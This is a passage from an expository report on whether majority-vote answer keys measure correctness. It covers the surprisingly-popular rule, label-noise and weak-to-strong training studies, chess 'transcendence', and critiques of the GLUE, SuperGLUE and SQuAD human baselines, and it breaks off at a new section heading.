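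The example assumes a standard by which the majority of 1959 could be wrong. Someone who thinks majority opinion settles what is right would have to say that excluding women was right in 1959 and had become wrong by 1971. Someone who denies that moral questions have correct answers can say that opinion changed, but not that it was corrected. Estlund's example of racist and sexist voters also assumes an independent standard, so a critic who uses it shares the jury theorem's central assumption.

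The example also relies on present-day moral judgment. Nearly everyone now condemns the exclusion of women, but if majorities were worthless as evidence, this agreement would add nothing to the case against exclusion. The condemnation has to rest on reasons, such as that women live under the laws too. Those reasons show that a large majority was wrong about a serious matter.

History is good evidence that competence varies greatly from question to question, which is a problem for Condorcet's original assumptions but compatible with Dietrich and Spiekermann's. Past cases of majority moral error don't show that majorities are wrong more often than right, because historians of moral error select the cases in which majorities were mistaken. They have little reason to mention the many questions on which past and present majorities agree, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's well.

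### Finding a better answer than the majority's

A majority can be wrong although some of the respondents have the evidence that settles the question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can side with such a minority. It works as follows:

1. Ask each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everybody's answers will divide.
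2. Average the predictions.
3. Choose the answer that more people gave than the average prediction implied.

They call this answer "surprisingly popular". In one of their studies, most respondents wrongly answered yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because they knew of it as a large and historic city. Those who answered no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who answered no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than its actual share, so the surprisingly popular answer was no.

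Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a model in which people know how the votes would divide in each of two possible worlds but not which world is actual. Suppose that 20 in 21 people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three would if it were not. Before consulting their own memories, people think there is a 7 in 12 chance that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule, someone inclined to answer yes is then two-thirds confident in that answer and predicts that 86 percent of people will answer yes. Someone inclined to answer no is five-sixths confident and predicts 71 percent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 67 percent of people answer yes, which is less than the average prediction of 81 percent.

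In a companion example about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, the starting beliefs are different but the votes and confidence are the same.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
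| Correct answer | no | yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must treat the two questions alike, so it will get one of them wrong. The predictions contain the information needed to tell the questions apart.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48 percent on the capitals but by only 14 percent on general knowledge. The art studies show where the gain came from. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of judging that a $100,000 work cost more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular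 rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 percent.

On the 290 items for which respondents also stated their confidence, the surprisingly popular rule made 22.2 percent fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prelec and colleagues also note that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong too.

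None of these studies included a moral question, but Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule where nobody can verify the answer, as in judgments of artistic merit or legal and historical disputes. Moral questions might seem a natural addition, since an early opponent of slavery, like the person who knew about Harrisburg, would have expected to be outnumbered.

But so would someone with an eccentric and mistaken moral view. The rule would favour that view whenever its few supporters were more numerous than people expected, which could happen just because the majority overestimated its own size. The guarantee that Prelec and colleagues prove also requires people to know roughly how opinion would divide if the other answer were true. It is hard to say how many people would condemn eating meat in a world that differed from this one only in whether eating meat was wrong. Without an independent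 standard, a trial on moral questions could not show which was right when the rule and the majority disagreed.

The factual results still matter when comparing models with crowds, because they show that the respondents' majority label may fall short of what the respondents jointly know.

### What a majority key leaves open

A randomly chosen person is, by definition, more likely than not to agree with the majority opinion of their own population. Condorcet's theorem therefore applies to a random panel judged against that opinion, without any assumption about moral insight, and a larger panel will identify the majority answer more reliably. Concluding that this answer is also morally correct requires the disputed assumption that people tend to be right.

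Suppose that 101 respondents answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and that about 60 of them give the majority answer on each question. A model that matches every majority label scores 100, and the average respondent scores about 60. If each respondent has a 0.6 chance of answering a question correctly and their votes are independent, the model gives the morally correct answer to about 98 questions and the average respondent to about 60. If that chance is 0.4, the model is right on about 2 questions and the average respondent on about 40. Jury theorems concern how often the crowd is right by a standard independent of its own answers. A score against the crowd does not show this, because the recorded answers and the benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

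## Models trained on noisy labels that outdo their labellers

A model trained only on people's answers can give better answers than any of those people. Researchers have studied this mainly in image recognition and chess, where they can check answers against an independent standard. Much of the gain comes because training combines many people's answers, so such a model is more like a crowd than a person.

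### How training combines the answers

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. Under squared loss, the best output for an item is the mean of its labels. For the earlier ratings of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, an output of m has an average loss of 4 + (m − 5)², which is lowest when m is 5, the mean.

Cross-entropy, which Resnick and colleagues used to score probabilities, has a different optimum. If shares p₁ to p_K of people choose the K answers and the model gives them probabilities q₁ to q_K, then

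average loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K)

The average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people giving each answer. If 70 percent of people call an act wrong, a model that puts the probability of "wrong" at 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9.

A model that draws its answers at random from these probabilities will call the act wrong 70 percent of the time, like a randomly drawn respondent. If the model instead always picks the most probable answer, it will call the act wrong every time, as a majority vote would.

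A vote needs several labels per item, but a model can learn from one label per item because it pools labels across similar items. Suppose that 1,000 people each rate a different scenario, and that the population's mean ratings depend linearly on ten features, such as how much harm an act does. If individual ratings have a variance of 4, a regression with ten coefficients estimates the means with an average squared error of 4 × 10/1,000 = 0.04. Averaging 100 people's ratings of each scenario would give the same average squared error. The regression's accuracy depends on the ten features capturing everything that affects the means. If two scenarios match on all ten features but people judge them differently, the regression predicts the same rating for both.

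### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how much random error this averaging can remove. They added up to 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with the 10.1 expected from chance. A small neural network trained on this mixture still classified 91 percent of new digits correctly.

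Rolnick and colleagues could see this only because their test labels were clean. If the test labels had been as noisy as the training labels, the same network would have scored about 10.8 percent and a perfect network 10.9 percent.

The random labels did so little harm because they pulled the network in all directions and roughly cancelled out. But the network needed more data as the noise increased. To reach 90 percent accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

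In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely fell until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. The share of correct labels therefore matters less than whether the correct label is the most common one.

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) got a similar result by changing 80 percent of the digit labels to a randomly chosen wrong digit. Their network misclassified only 8.23 percent of new digits, compared with 1.01 percent after training on correct labels. The noise still removed much of the information in the labels, since about 1,000 correct labels would have done as well as the full noisy set.

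Guan and colleagues' main study used real disagreement among ophthalmologists who graded diabetic eye disease on a five-level scale. The doctors agreed with one another on 55.4 percent of images, and with their own earlier grades on 70.7 percent. The researchers trained networks on 126,522 images and tested them against grades that three retina specialists had settled by discussion. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion had an error rate of 23.83 percent. Predicting each doctor's grade separately and averaging the predictions lowered it to 21.86 percent, and weighting some doctors more than others lowered it to 20.58 percent.

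An equal-weight average can therefore waste information, even for a model that learns from it. However, the study compares training methods and does not score the doctors on the test images. It also set the weights by how well the modelled doctors' combined predictions matched their colleagues' grades. On moral questions, the same procedure would tend to give more weight to people whose views resemble other people's.

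*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, by Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), shows how to judge workers' reliability when each item has only one label. They train a model on the raw labels, compare each worker's labels with the model's predictions, and retrain it with more weight on labels from workers who agree with it. For yes-or-no labels from equally reliable workers, they prove that the best use of a fixed budget is to label as many items as possible, once each, provided the workers are right at least 82.5 percent of the time.

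In simulations with ten kinds of image, labelling each image once was best even when only a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest answered at random. On a set of real photographs, each labelled by about nine workers, the new method did modestly better than training on majority votes, with an F1 score of 0.451 against 0.433. Training on the reference labels gave 0.512.

The method treats workers who keep disagreeing with the model as unreliable. That is reasonable for labelling photographs, but on moral questions it would also treat dissenters as unreliable.

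### Chess models that outplay their teachers

These experiments are early ones, and most of them simulated the labellers' mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used games by real players and gave the effect a formal definition. They call the people whose behaviour a model imitates "experts", however weak they are, and say that the model transcends them if

expected reward of the model > expected reward of the best expert

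In chess, the reward of a move can be the resulting chance of winning.

Their first result is that imitation alone never produces transcendence when every expert faces the same questions and contributes equally, data are unlimited and the model can fit any pattern. Under these assumptions, cross-entropy makes the model's probabilities the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model draws its answers from them at random, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

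Lowering the temperature changes this. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 66, 24 and 11 percent, and a temperature of 0.1 gives the leading move over 99 percent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always picking the most probable answer earns more than the best expert does.

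A model can outdo the single expert who labelled its training data if that person usually finds the right answer but sometimes answers at random. It can also outdo a group of experts who know different things. Suppose ten people answer questions with ten options, and each person knows the answers to a different tenth of the questions and guesses on the rest. Each is right 19 percent of the time. On every question, the correct answer gets 19 percent of the combined probability and each wrong one gets 9 percent, so a model that picks the most probable answer is always right.

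To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games from the website Lichess between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received only the text of the moves and the result, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and the results gave it a rating on the same scale as the players' ratings.

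| Highest-rated player in the training games | Result at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Rating of about 1500 (about 1450 elsewhere in the paper) |
| 1300 | Rating of about 1500 |
| 1500 | No transcendence |

At a temperature of 1, where the theory rules out transcendence, the networks did not surpass the best players they were trained on. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

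Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect disappeared at 1500 because stronger players' choices are less varied. They say a 1000-rated player can be seen as a noisy 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. Moves were indeed less varied in the training sets with higher rating limits. But this comparison covers only three datasets, and only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle game. The two successful networks might also have stopped near 1500 because a small network can't play much better without the board position as input.

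The networks beat individual players, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them against a team of those players voting on each move. In their theory, a model at very low temperature is equivalent to such a vote. In practice, counting recorded moves would not be enough to match the network, because most positions after about move 15 do not appear in the training games. The network has to predict from similar positions what the players would have done. A large team of 1000-rated players who voted on every position might still play just as well. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

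### Which routes lead past the pooled view

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outdo every person it imitates: denoising, selection and generalization. They tested these by training language models on facts written by simulated experts. The facts were invented, so the models could not have seen them before.

Denoising is the averaging described above. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. Denoising brings a model closer to the majority answer of the whole population, so it can help the model outperform a small panel, whose majority answer depends partly on chance, but it can't help the model outperform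 the population's majority answer.

Selection works when people write more about what they know. Suppose 10 people in 100 understand an issue and the other 90 share a misconception. If each of the 10 writes 20 posts about it and each of the 90 writes one, the text contains 200 correct statements and 90 wrong ones. A model that imitates the text will give the correct answer, but in a survey that asks everyone once, 90 percent of people will give the wrong one.

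In the experiments on selection, a model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

average of (reward of a − reward of b) × (share of text by a − share of text by b) > 0

where the average is over questions. Put simply, the expert who knows more about a question must tend to write more of the text about it.

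Selection can therefore let a model outperform an equal-weight vote of the population. But annotated moral datasets remove this advantage, because each annotator normally gives one answer per item whether or not she has thought about the subject. A language model could still gain the advantage from its pretraining text, but this is doubtful for moral questions, since the people who write most about abortion or immigration may be the most committed rather than the best informed.

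Through generalization, a model combines knowledge that different people hold. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that each required two linked facts from different areas of expertise, so no expert knew both. A model answering directly got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut that used only how often words occurred together. The model reached 37 percent when its training text was more varied in wording, and over 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step.

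Combining what different people know is the clearest way for a model to beat the respondents' aggregate, because a vote can't choose an answer that nobody gives. For example, one group might know that a farming practice causes severe pain, while another has thought hard about when causing pain is justified. A model could combine their knowledge and condemn the practice even if most people in both groups accept it. But the conclusion is only as good as its premises, and a benchmark based on a survey of the same people would count it as an error.

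### Random errors and systematic ones

Like averaging over a larger panel, training on more labels reduces random error but leaves any bias that the labellers share. Squared loss therefore drives the model towards the true value plus that bias.

When the labels are categories, picking the most probable answer can make a shared error worse, as a majority vote does when most voters are wrong. If 55 percent of labels on one kind of question contain the same mistake, a model that has learned the distribution perfectly and picks the most probable answer will make that mistake every time. Rolnick and colleagues did not test this case, because their experiments stopped at the point where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one.

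A student model doesn't learn some of its teacher's consistent errors because it can't easily represent them. Suppose the true values of three items in a row are 1, 2 and 3, but the teacher always labels them 2, 0 and 4. If the student can fit only straight lines, the best fit to those labels gives exactly 1, 2 and 3, because the teacher's errors, though consistent, don't fit a line. If the teacher instead labels every item one point too high, the labels 2, 3 and 4 lie on a line, and the student copies the whole error.

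More generally, suppose that the student's possible answers include the truth and every mixture of any two possible answers. If the student picks the possible answers closest to the teacher's labels, geometry guarantees that

student's squared error ≤ teacher's squared error − squared distance between student and teacher

The last term is called the misfit. *Trust Functions* (2026), a study of how students can learn when to trust weak labels, credits Charikar and colleagues with describing such gains in terms of misfit. In the example with errors that don't fit a line, the teacher's squared errors total 6, the misfit is also 6, and the student's error is zero. The guarantee is of little use if the truth is not among the student's possible answers, and nobody can check that for a moral question without already knowing the answer.

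### Weak teachers and strong students

The main experiments on correcting a teacher's consistent errors come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small language models to stand in for the people. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and let it label new examples, mistakes included.
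2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the large model 80 after training on correct labels, the student has recovered half of the gap.

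The students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language datasets, they typically recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers and over 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size. They did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, usually recovering about 10 percent. This task is arguably the most like moral judgment, because its labels record which answer people think is better.

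Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the large models had learned before seeing the teacher's labels. On this account, the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. *DC-W2S* (2026), which selects useful training examples from noisy labels in biology, likewise distinguishes between combining labels and relying on a student's better internal representations.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When teacher and student were far apart in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student fitted the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by rewarding students for confidence in their own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered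 on the language datasets from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, though it helped little or did harm in some other settings.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human teachers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than the large models in the study copied a small model's errors. The large models had also been trained on a great deal of text by competent people, which probably included material similar to the test questions. None of their methods worked consistently in every setting.

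More recent work has not removed these problems. *Trust Functions* notes that students trained on weak labels still generally perform worse than models trained on correct ones. It also warns that wrong labels given with high confidence can derail training when the new material differs from what the teacher learned from.

Four of the 22 language datasets come from the ETHICS collection and cover justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. Burns and colleagues hid the datasets' names in their detailed results, so readers cannot tell how well students did on the moral questions. The "correct" labels in ETHICS also come from people, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would only have matched human labels more closely than its teacher did.

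### From chess to moral labels

Averaging works on moral ratings as it does on chess moves. A model trained on one rating per scenario can predict the population's mean better than nearly any rater does, even if the whole population is mistaken. We should therefore expect a capable model trained on human answers to score well against an aggregate answer key.

Chess differs in that a game shows whether the combined choice is good. If Zhang and colleagues had scored their networks by how often they chose the most popular human move, lowering the temperature would also have raised the scores, even if the popular moves were weak. Moral benchmarks with an aggregate key score models this way.

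An unpopular chess move is also more likely to be a mistake than an unpopular moral answer. If people split 55 to 45 over whether an act is wrong, part of the split is momentary noise, but much of it may be stable conviction. A model that picks the most probable answer removes both, and the labels don't show whether the 45 percent were mistaken.

It would also be inconclusive if a model disagreed with its annotators and seemed wiser than they were. As Burns and colleagues' second caveat suggests, a language model may correct a small group of annotators by drawing on text written by many other people. The model would then have gone beyond the small group's pooled view, but perhaps only by adopting the pooled view of a larger group with its own prejudices.

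The retinal study by Guan and colleagues suggests a partial test. Researchers could train a model on quick moral judgments, then ask a separate panel to discuss new cases at length and agree on answers. If the model matched the panel's answers more closely than the majority of quick judgments on the same cases did, it would have beaten the aggregate of quick judgments by a standard many people would accept. But a prejudice shared by all the panel's members would probably survive the discussion.

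## The GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD human baselines

When researchers say that a language model has passed human performance, they usually mean that it has beaten a benchmark's human baseline, the published score for people on that benchmark. Between 2018 and 2021, models passed the human baselines of SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, three well-known tests of language understanding. The baseline was the performance of individuals on some tasks and the majority vote of five people on others.

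### What the tests ask

GLUE has nine tasks about single sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE has eight harder tasks. In one, the reader sees a passage about a soft drink and answers whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. In another, Word in Context, the reader decides whether "board" has the same meaning in "room and board" and "he nailed boards across the windows". In SQuAD, the reader marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question.

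Many of these tasks take their answer key from a source other than the people who supplied the baseline, such as dictionaries for Word in Context. The panel's vote can therefore score below 100 percent, and a model can beat it. Neither is possible when the panel's own vote is the key.

### Five crowdworkers on GLUE

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to measure the human baseline on GLUE. For each task, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples with answers they could check. They had to get at least 65 percent right to qualify. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task. Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote of the five, except on a task that rates how similar two sentences are, where they averaged the ratings. These combined answers scored an average of 87.1 over the nine tasks, compared with 80.5 for BERT, a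 language model from Google, and 83.9 for the best system at the time.

That was in May 2019. By early July another system had reached 88.4. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) describe this in *SuperGLUE* as surpassing non-expert humans, though more precisely it had surpassed panels of five non-experts. Expert panels could do better. On the grammar task, the crowdworkers' vote scored 66.4 on a correlation scale that runs to 100, while a vote of five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

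BERT already beat the workers on three of the nine tasks. Its largest lead was in judging whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, which it did with 89.3 percent accuracy, against the workers' 80.4. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had practised on 20, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell to 77.8 percent. Much of its lead therefore came from learning this dataset's labelling conventions.

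Nangia and Bowman also scored the examples on which all five workers agreed. The workers' average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. The workers' scores rose especially on the two paraphrase tasks. Nangia and Bowman take this as a sign that imprecise guidelines had lowered the workers' scores.

This selection favours people even if the guidelines are perfect. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94.2 percent of the time. When all five agree, they are right 99.9 percent of the time, because all five rarely make a mistake on the same question. Selecting the examples on which five separately trained copies of BERT agreed would help BERT in a similar way.

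When all five workers gave the same answer on a Quora pair, that answer differed from the answer key 10.6 percent of the time. Independent mistakes can't explain so many disagreements. Either the workers misunderstood the task in the same way or the key was wrong, and in both cases a larger panel would have scored no better on those examples.

### SuperGLUE's 89.8

Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE because GLUE had become too easy for machines. On SuperGLUE, the human average was 89.8, and their best BERT-based system scored 71.5.

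The size of people's lead on SuperGLUE partly reflects how its tasks were chosen. SuperGLUE dropped several tasks on which BERT did better than people or nearly as well. On a paraphrase task, BERT had scored 91.9 percent and people 84. Another task was to predict how much empathy and distress readers felt at news stories. BERT's predictions of distress had a correlation of 0.55 with the readers' reports, compared with 0.35 for the crowdworkers' predictions. People's lead on SuperGLUE is therefore weak evidence of how they compared with machines on language tasks in general.

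Microsoft's DeBERTa was among the first systems to pass the SuperGLUE human baseline, scoring 90.3 at the start of 2021. The baseline, which it beat by half a point, was an average of eight human scores that researchers had produced in different ways.

| Test | How the human answers were scored | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Vote of five, 100 items | 89.0 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | Vote of five, 100 items | 100 |
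| Pronouns (WSC) | Vote of five, all 146 items | 100 |
| Entailment (RTE) | Vote of five, 500 items | 93.6 |
| Multi-sentence reading (MultiRC) | Vote of four, 166 items | 81.8 |
| Word in Context (WiC) | Average of four individuals, 100 items each | 80.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | One person against the other people's answers | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Majority vote, about five answers per question | 89.5 |

A system that beats the Word in Context baseline does better than the average respondent, while one that beats the entailment baseline does better than the combined answers of five respondents.

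Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) created Word in Context (*WiC*) partly because simple models had already passed the human level on an older test of word similarity. The correct answers on that test are the mean of ten people's ratings, and the human level is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of the others', 0.52. A simple model reached 0.65. Any two raters correlated at only 0.35, so the Spearman-Brown and attenuation formulas give about 0.54 for one person against the others' average, close to the observed 0.52, and a ceiling of about 0.92 for a model. The 0.52 is therefore only a typical individual's score, although Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados call it an upper bound.

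### Several human scores for SQuAD

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported a human F1 score of 86.8, where F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the key's. The SQuAD leaderboard later listed a human score of 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016) attributes a figure of 90.5 to Rajpurkar and colleagues and gives 80.7 using a different method. A system that scored 85 would therefore have been above the lowest of these four human scores and below the other three.

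The SQuAD 1.1 human baseline also puts the person at a disadvantage. Each test question has at least three human answers. One is treated as the person's attempt and the others as the key, and an attempt gets credit for its best match. When there are three answers, a system is scored against all three and the person against only two, so the system has one more chance to match. If any two answers matched 70 percent of the time, and the matches were independent, the person would find a match 91 percent of the time and an equally good system 97.3 percent of the time.

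SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage does not answer, and its researchers used a majority vote as the human answer. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first system to pass the earlier SQuAD baseline to September 2018, and the first to pass the 2.0 baseline to March 2019. The "human" that models beat was therefore a single person on the earlier baseline and a small panel on SQuAD 2.0.

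### One person or a vote of five

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) measured how much voting raises the human score. The task is to choose which of four events most plausibly happens next in a video. On 100 questions, one crowdworker scored 82.8 percent, a vote of three 85 and a vote of five 88. The paper's first author, serving as the expert, scored 85.0. *BERT* (2018) reports 86.3 percent for its model, which beats the single worker, the vote of three and the expert, but not the vote of five. These differences are small, given that the standard error of a human score on 100 questions is more than 3 points.

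If the workers' mistakes had been independent, a vote of five would have scored at least 96 percent. Voting raised the measured score by about 5 points instead of 13, so the workers must often have missed the same questions.

Word in Context has no published five-person vote, but one can estimate its accuracy. The four annotators scored 79, 79, 80 and 82 percent. Two of them labelled the same 50 items and agreed on 80 percent of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on only 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²). The higher figure suggests that people find the same items hard, though with 50 items the difference is a little under two standard errors.

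The estimate depends on how the mistakes are spread across the items. In all four cases below, one person scores 80 percent. The last column shows what SuperGLUE's human average would be if only this task's baseline changed.

| Assumption | Two people agree | Vote of five | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an 80% chance on every item | 68% | 94.2% | 91.6 |
| 60% of items are obvious, and people guess on the rest | 80% | 80.0% | 89.8 |
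| Difficulty varies smoothly between items (a beta distribution) | 80% | 83.7% | 90.2 |
| Everyone contradicts the key on 8.6% of items and has an 87.5% chance on the rest | 80% | 90.0% | 91.0 |

In the second case, voting doesn't help, because when people are guessing, their majority answer is also a guess. In the fourth, voting corrects most individual lapses but not the items on which everyone disagrees with the answer key. The published figures fit the last three cases equally well, so a majority vote of five people might have scored anywhere from 80 to 90 percent.

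DeBERTa would have lost its lead if the vote had scored above about 84 percent. Its score of 90.3 would have been below the human average in the first and fourth cases. If researchers had instead averaged individuals' scores on the tasks where they used votes, the baseline would probably have been lower and systems would have passed it sooner.

### Tedeschi and colleagues' critique

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that claims of superhuman performance on these benchmarks are not well founded. In their comparison, the best systems outscore people on 6 of SuperGLUE's 10 test sets (eight tasks and two diagnostic sets). The largest lead is 7.8 points, on multi-sentence reading.

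One of the six leads is doubtful. On a diagnostic set for gender bias, a system called Vega v2 had a gender parity score of 100, and people had a score of 99.3. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs for which changing the pronoun's gender doesn't change the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can score 100 by always giving the same answer. Vega v2 did no better than chance on the other diagnostic set, and the other four systems in the comparison had lower parity scores than people. The leads on five of the eight main tasks are clearer.

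Tedeschi and colleagues' most prominent complaint is that people and systems took different tests. Systems answered every item, while people answered every item on only three of the ten tasks and just 3 percent of the yes-or-no questions. Tedeschi and colleagues include this among the factors that favour systems, but testing people on a random sample makes their score less precise without lowering it on average. People scored 89 percent on 100 yes-or-no questions, so the standard error is about 3 points, nearly as large as the best system's lead of 3.4 points on that task. By a rough calculation, item sampling alone gives SuperGLUE's human average a standard error of about half a point, as large as DeBERTa's lead.

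A perfect human score is also uncertain when it comes from a small sample. People answered all 100 of their items correctly on the cause-and-effect task, but a panel with a true error rate of 3 percent would do so about one time in twenty. The best system scored 99.4 percent on the full test, so these scores don't establish whether people or the system did better.

Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour for a reading task based on news articles to $23.75 for the tasks that SuperGLUE's researchers ran themselves. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered human scores. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that varied pay on any of these tasks, and the human score on the $3.60 task was still 91.7.

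Their examples of faulty answer keys are more damaging. One passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key lists "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. In another item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. A careful reader loses points on such items, while a system may gain them if its training examples contain the same quirks. In one SuperGLUE task, for instance, a claim is usually marked false when the speaker says "I don't think" before it. A system can learn this pattern in training, but a person may reasonably object that the speaker could be wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues found these cases by hand and do not estimate how common they are, so the effect on the scores is unknown.

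They also gave six Word in Context items to 25 people at a conference in Copenhagen. The majority vote matched the answer key on three of the six items, or 50 percent, and the average participant matched it about 52 percent of the time, so combining the answers did not help. On one item, 17 of the 24 people who answered thought that "fall" has different meanings in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the key marks the meanings as the same. At least three of the six items also appear in the paper's list of problematic cases, so the sample is probably harder than the test as a whole.

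It is unclear whether the participants or the dictionaries were wrong. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) explains that the task supplies no list of senses, so a model has to determine how finely to divide a word's meanings. The original annotators had no list either. A person who divides meanings more finely than the dictionary will disagree with the answer key even if they understand both sentences.

Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, and that without properly designed comparisons nobody can claim that humans are still better either. Correcting the flaws would not always raise human scores. Replacing the average with a vote would probably raise the human score on Word in Context, but using more test items could raise or lower a baseline.

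### How to report a human baseline

Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders describe their annotators, pay and train them properly, state whether the human score is an average or a vote, and publish every individual's answers. The last two recommendations help readers distinguish one person's performance from a panel's. With the individual answers, anyone can calculate the average respondent's score and the best respondent's score. Where several people answered the same items, it is also possible to calculate the score of a panel of any size up to the number who answered. In Word in Context, only two people answered the same items, which is too few for a vote.

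*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Researchers following it are asked to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. If researchers summarise the human scores with neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model, they must justify the choice. A majority vote would normally need justification, so the standard makes the average respondent the usual comparison.

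Researchers should report how they scored a human baseline as well as how many people took part. "Five annotators, 88 percent" could mean that five people averaged 88 percent or that their vote did, and on SWAG those two measures differed by about 5 points. Better pay, training and instructions can make individuals more accurate, but the score is still ambiguous unless the researchers state which measure they used.

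Developers have been slow to report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends piloting a test and calibrating its baselines before using it. It also recommends that researchers define correctness and explain why their answer key is valid. Readers need that information to tell whether the score of a panel's vote measures how often the panel was right or only how well it predicted other people's answers.

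## Everyday-norm surveys that rank models among respondents

A single published human baseline doesn't show how much people differ. Some survey researchers instead score every respondent separately and rank the model among them. Models have come first in one such survey and mostly below the middle in another, largely because the two surveys involved different tasks.

### First among 555 Americans

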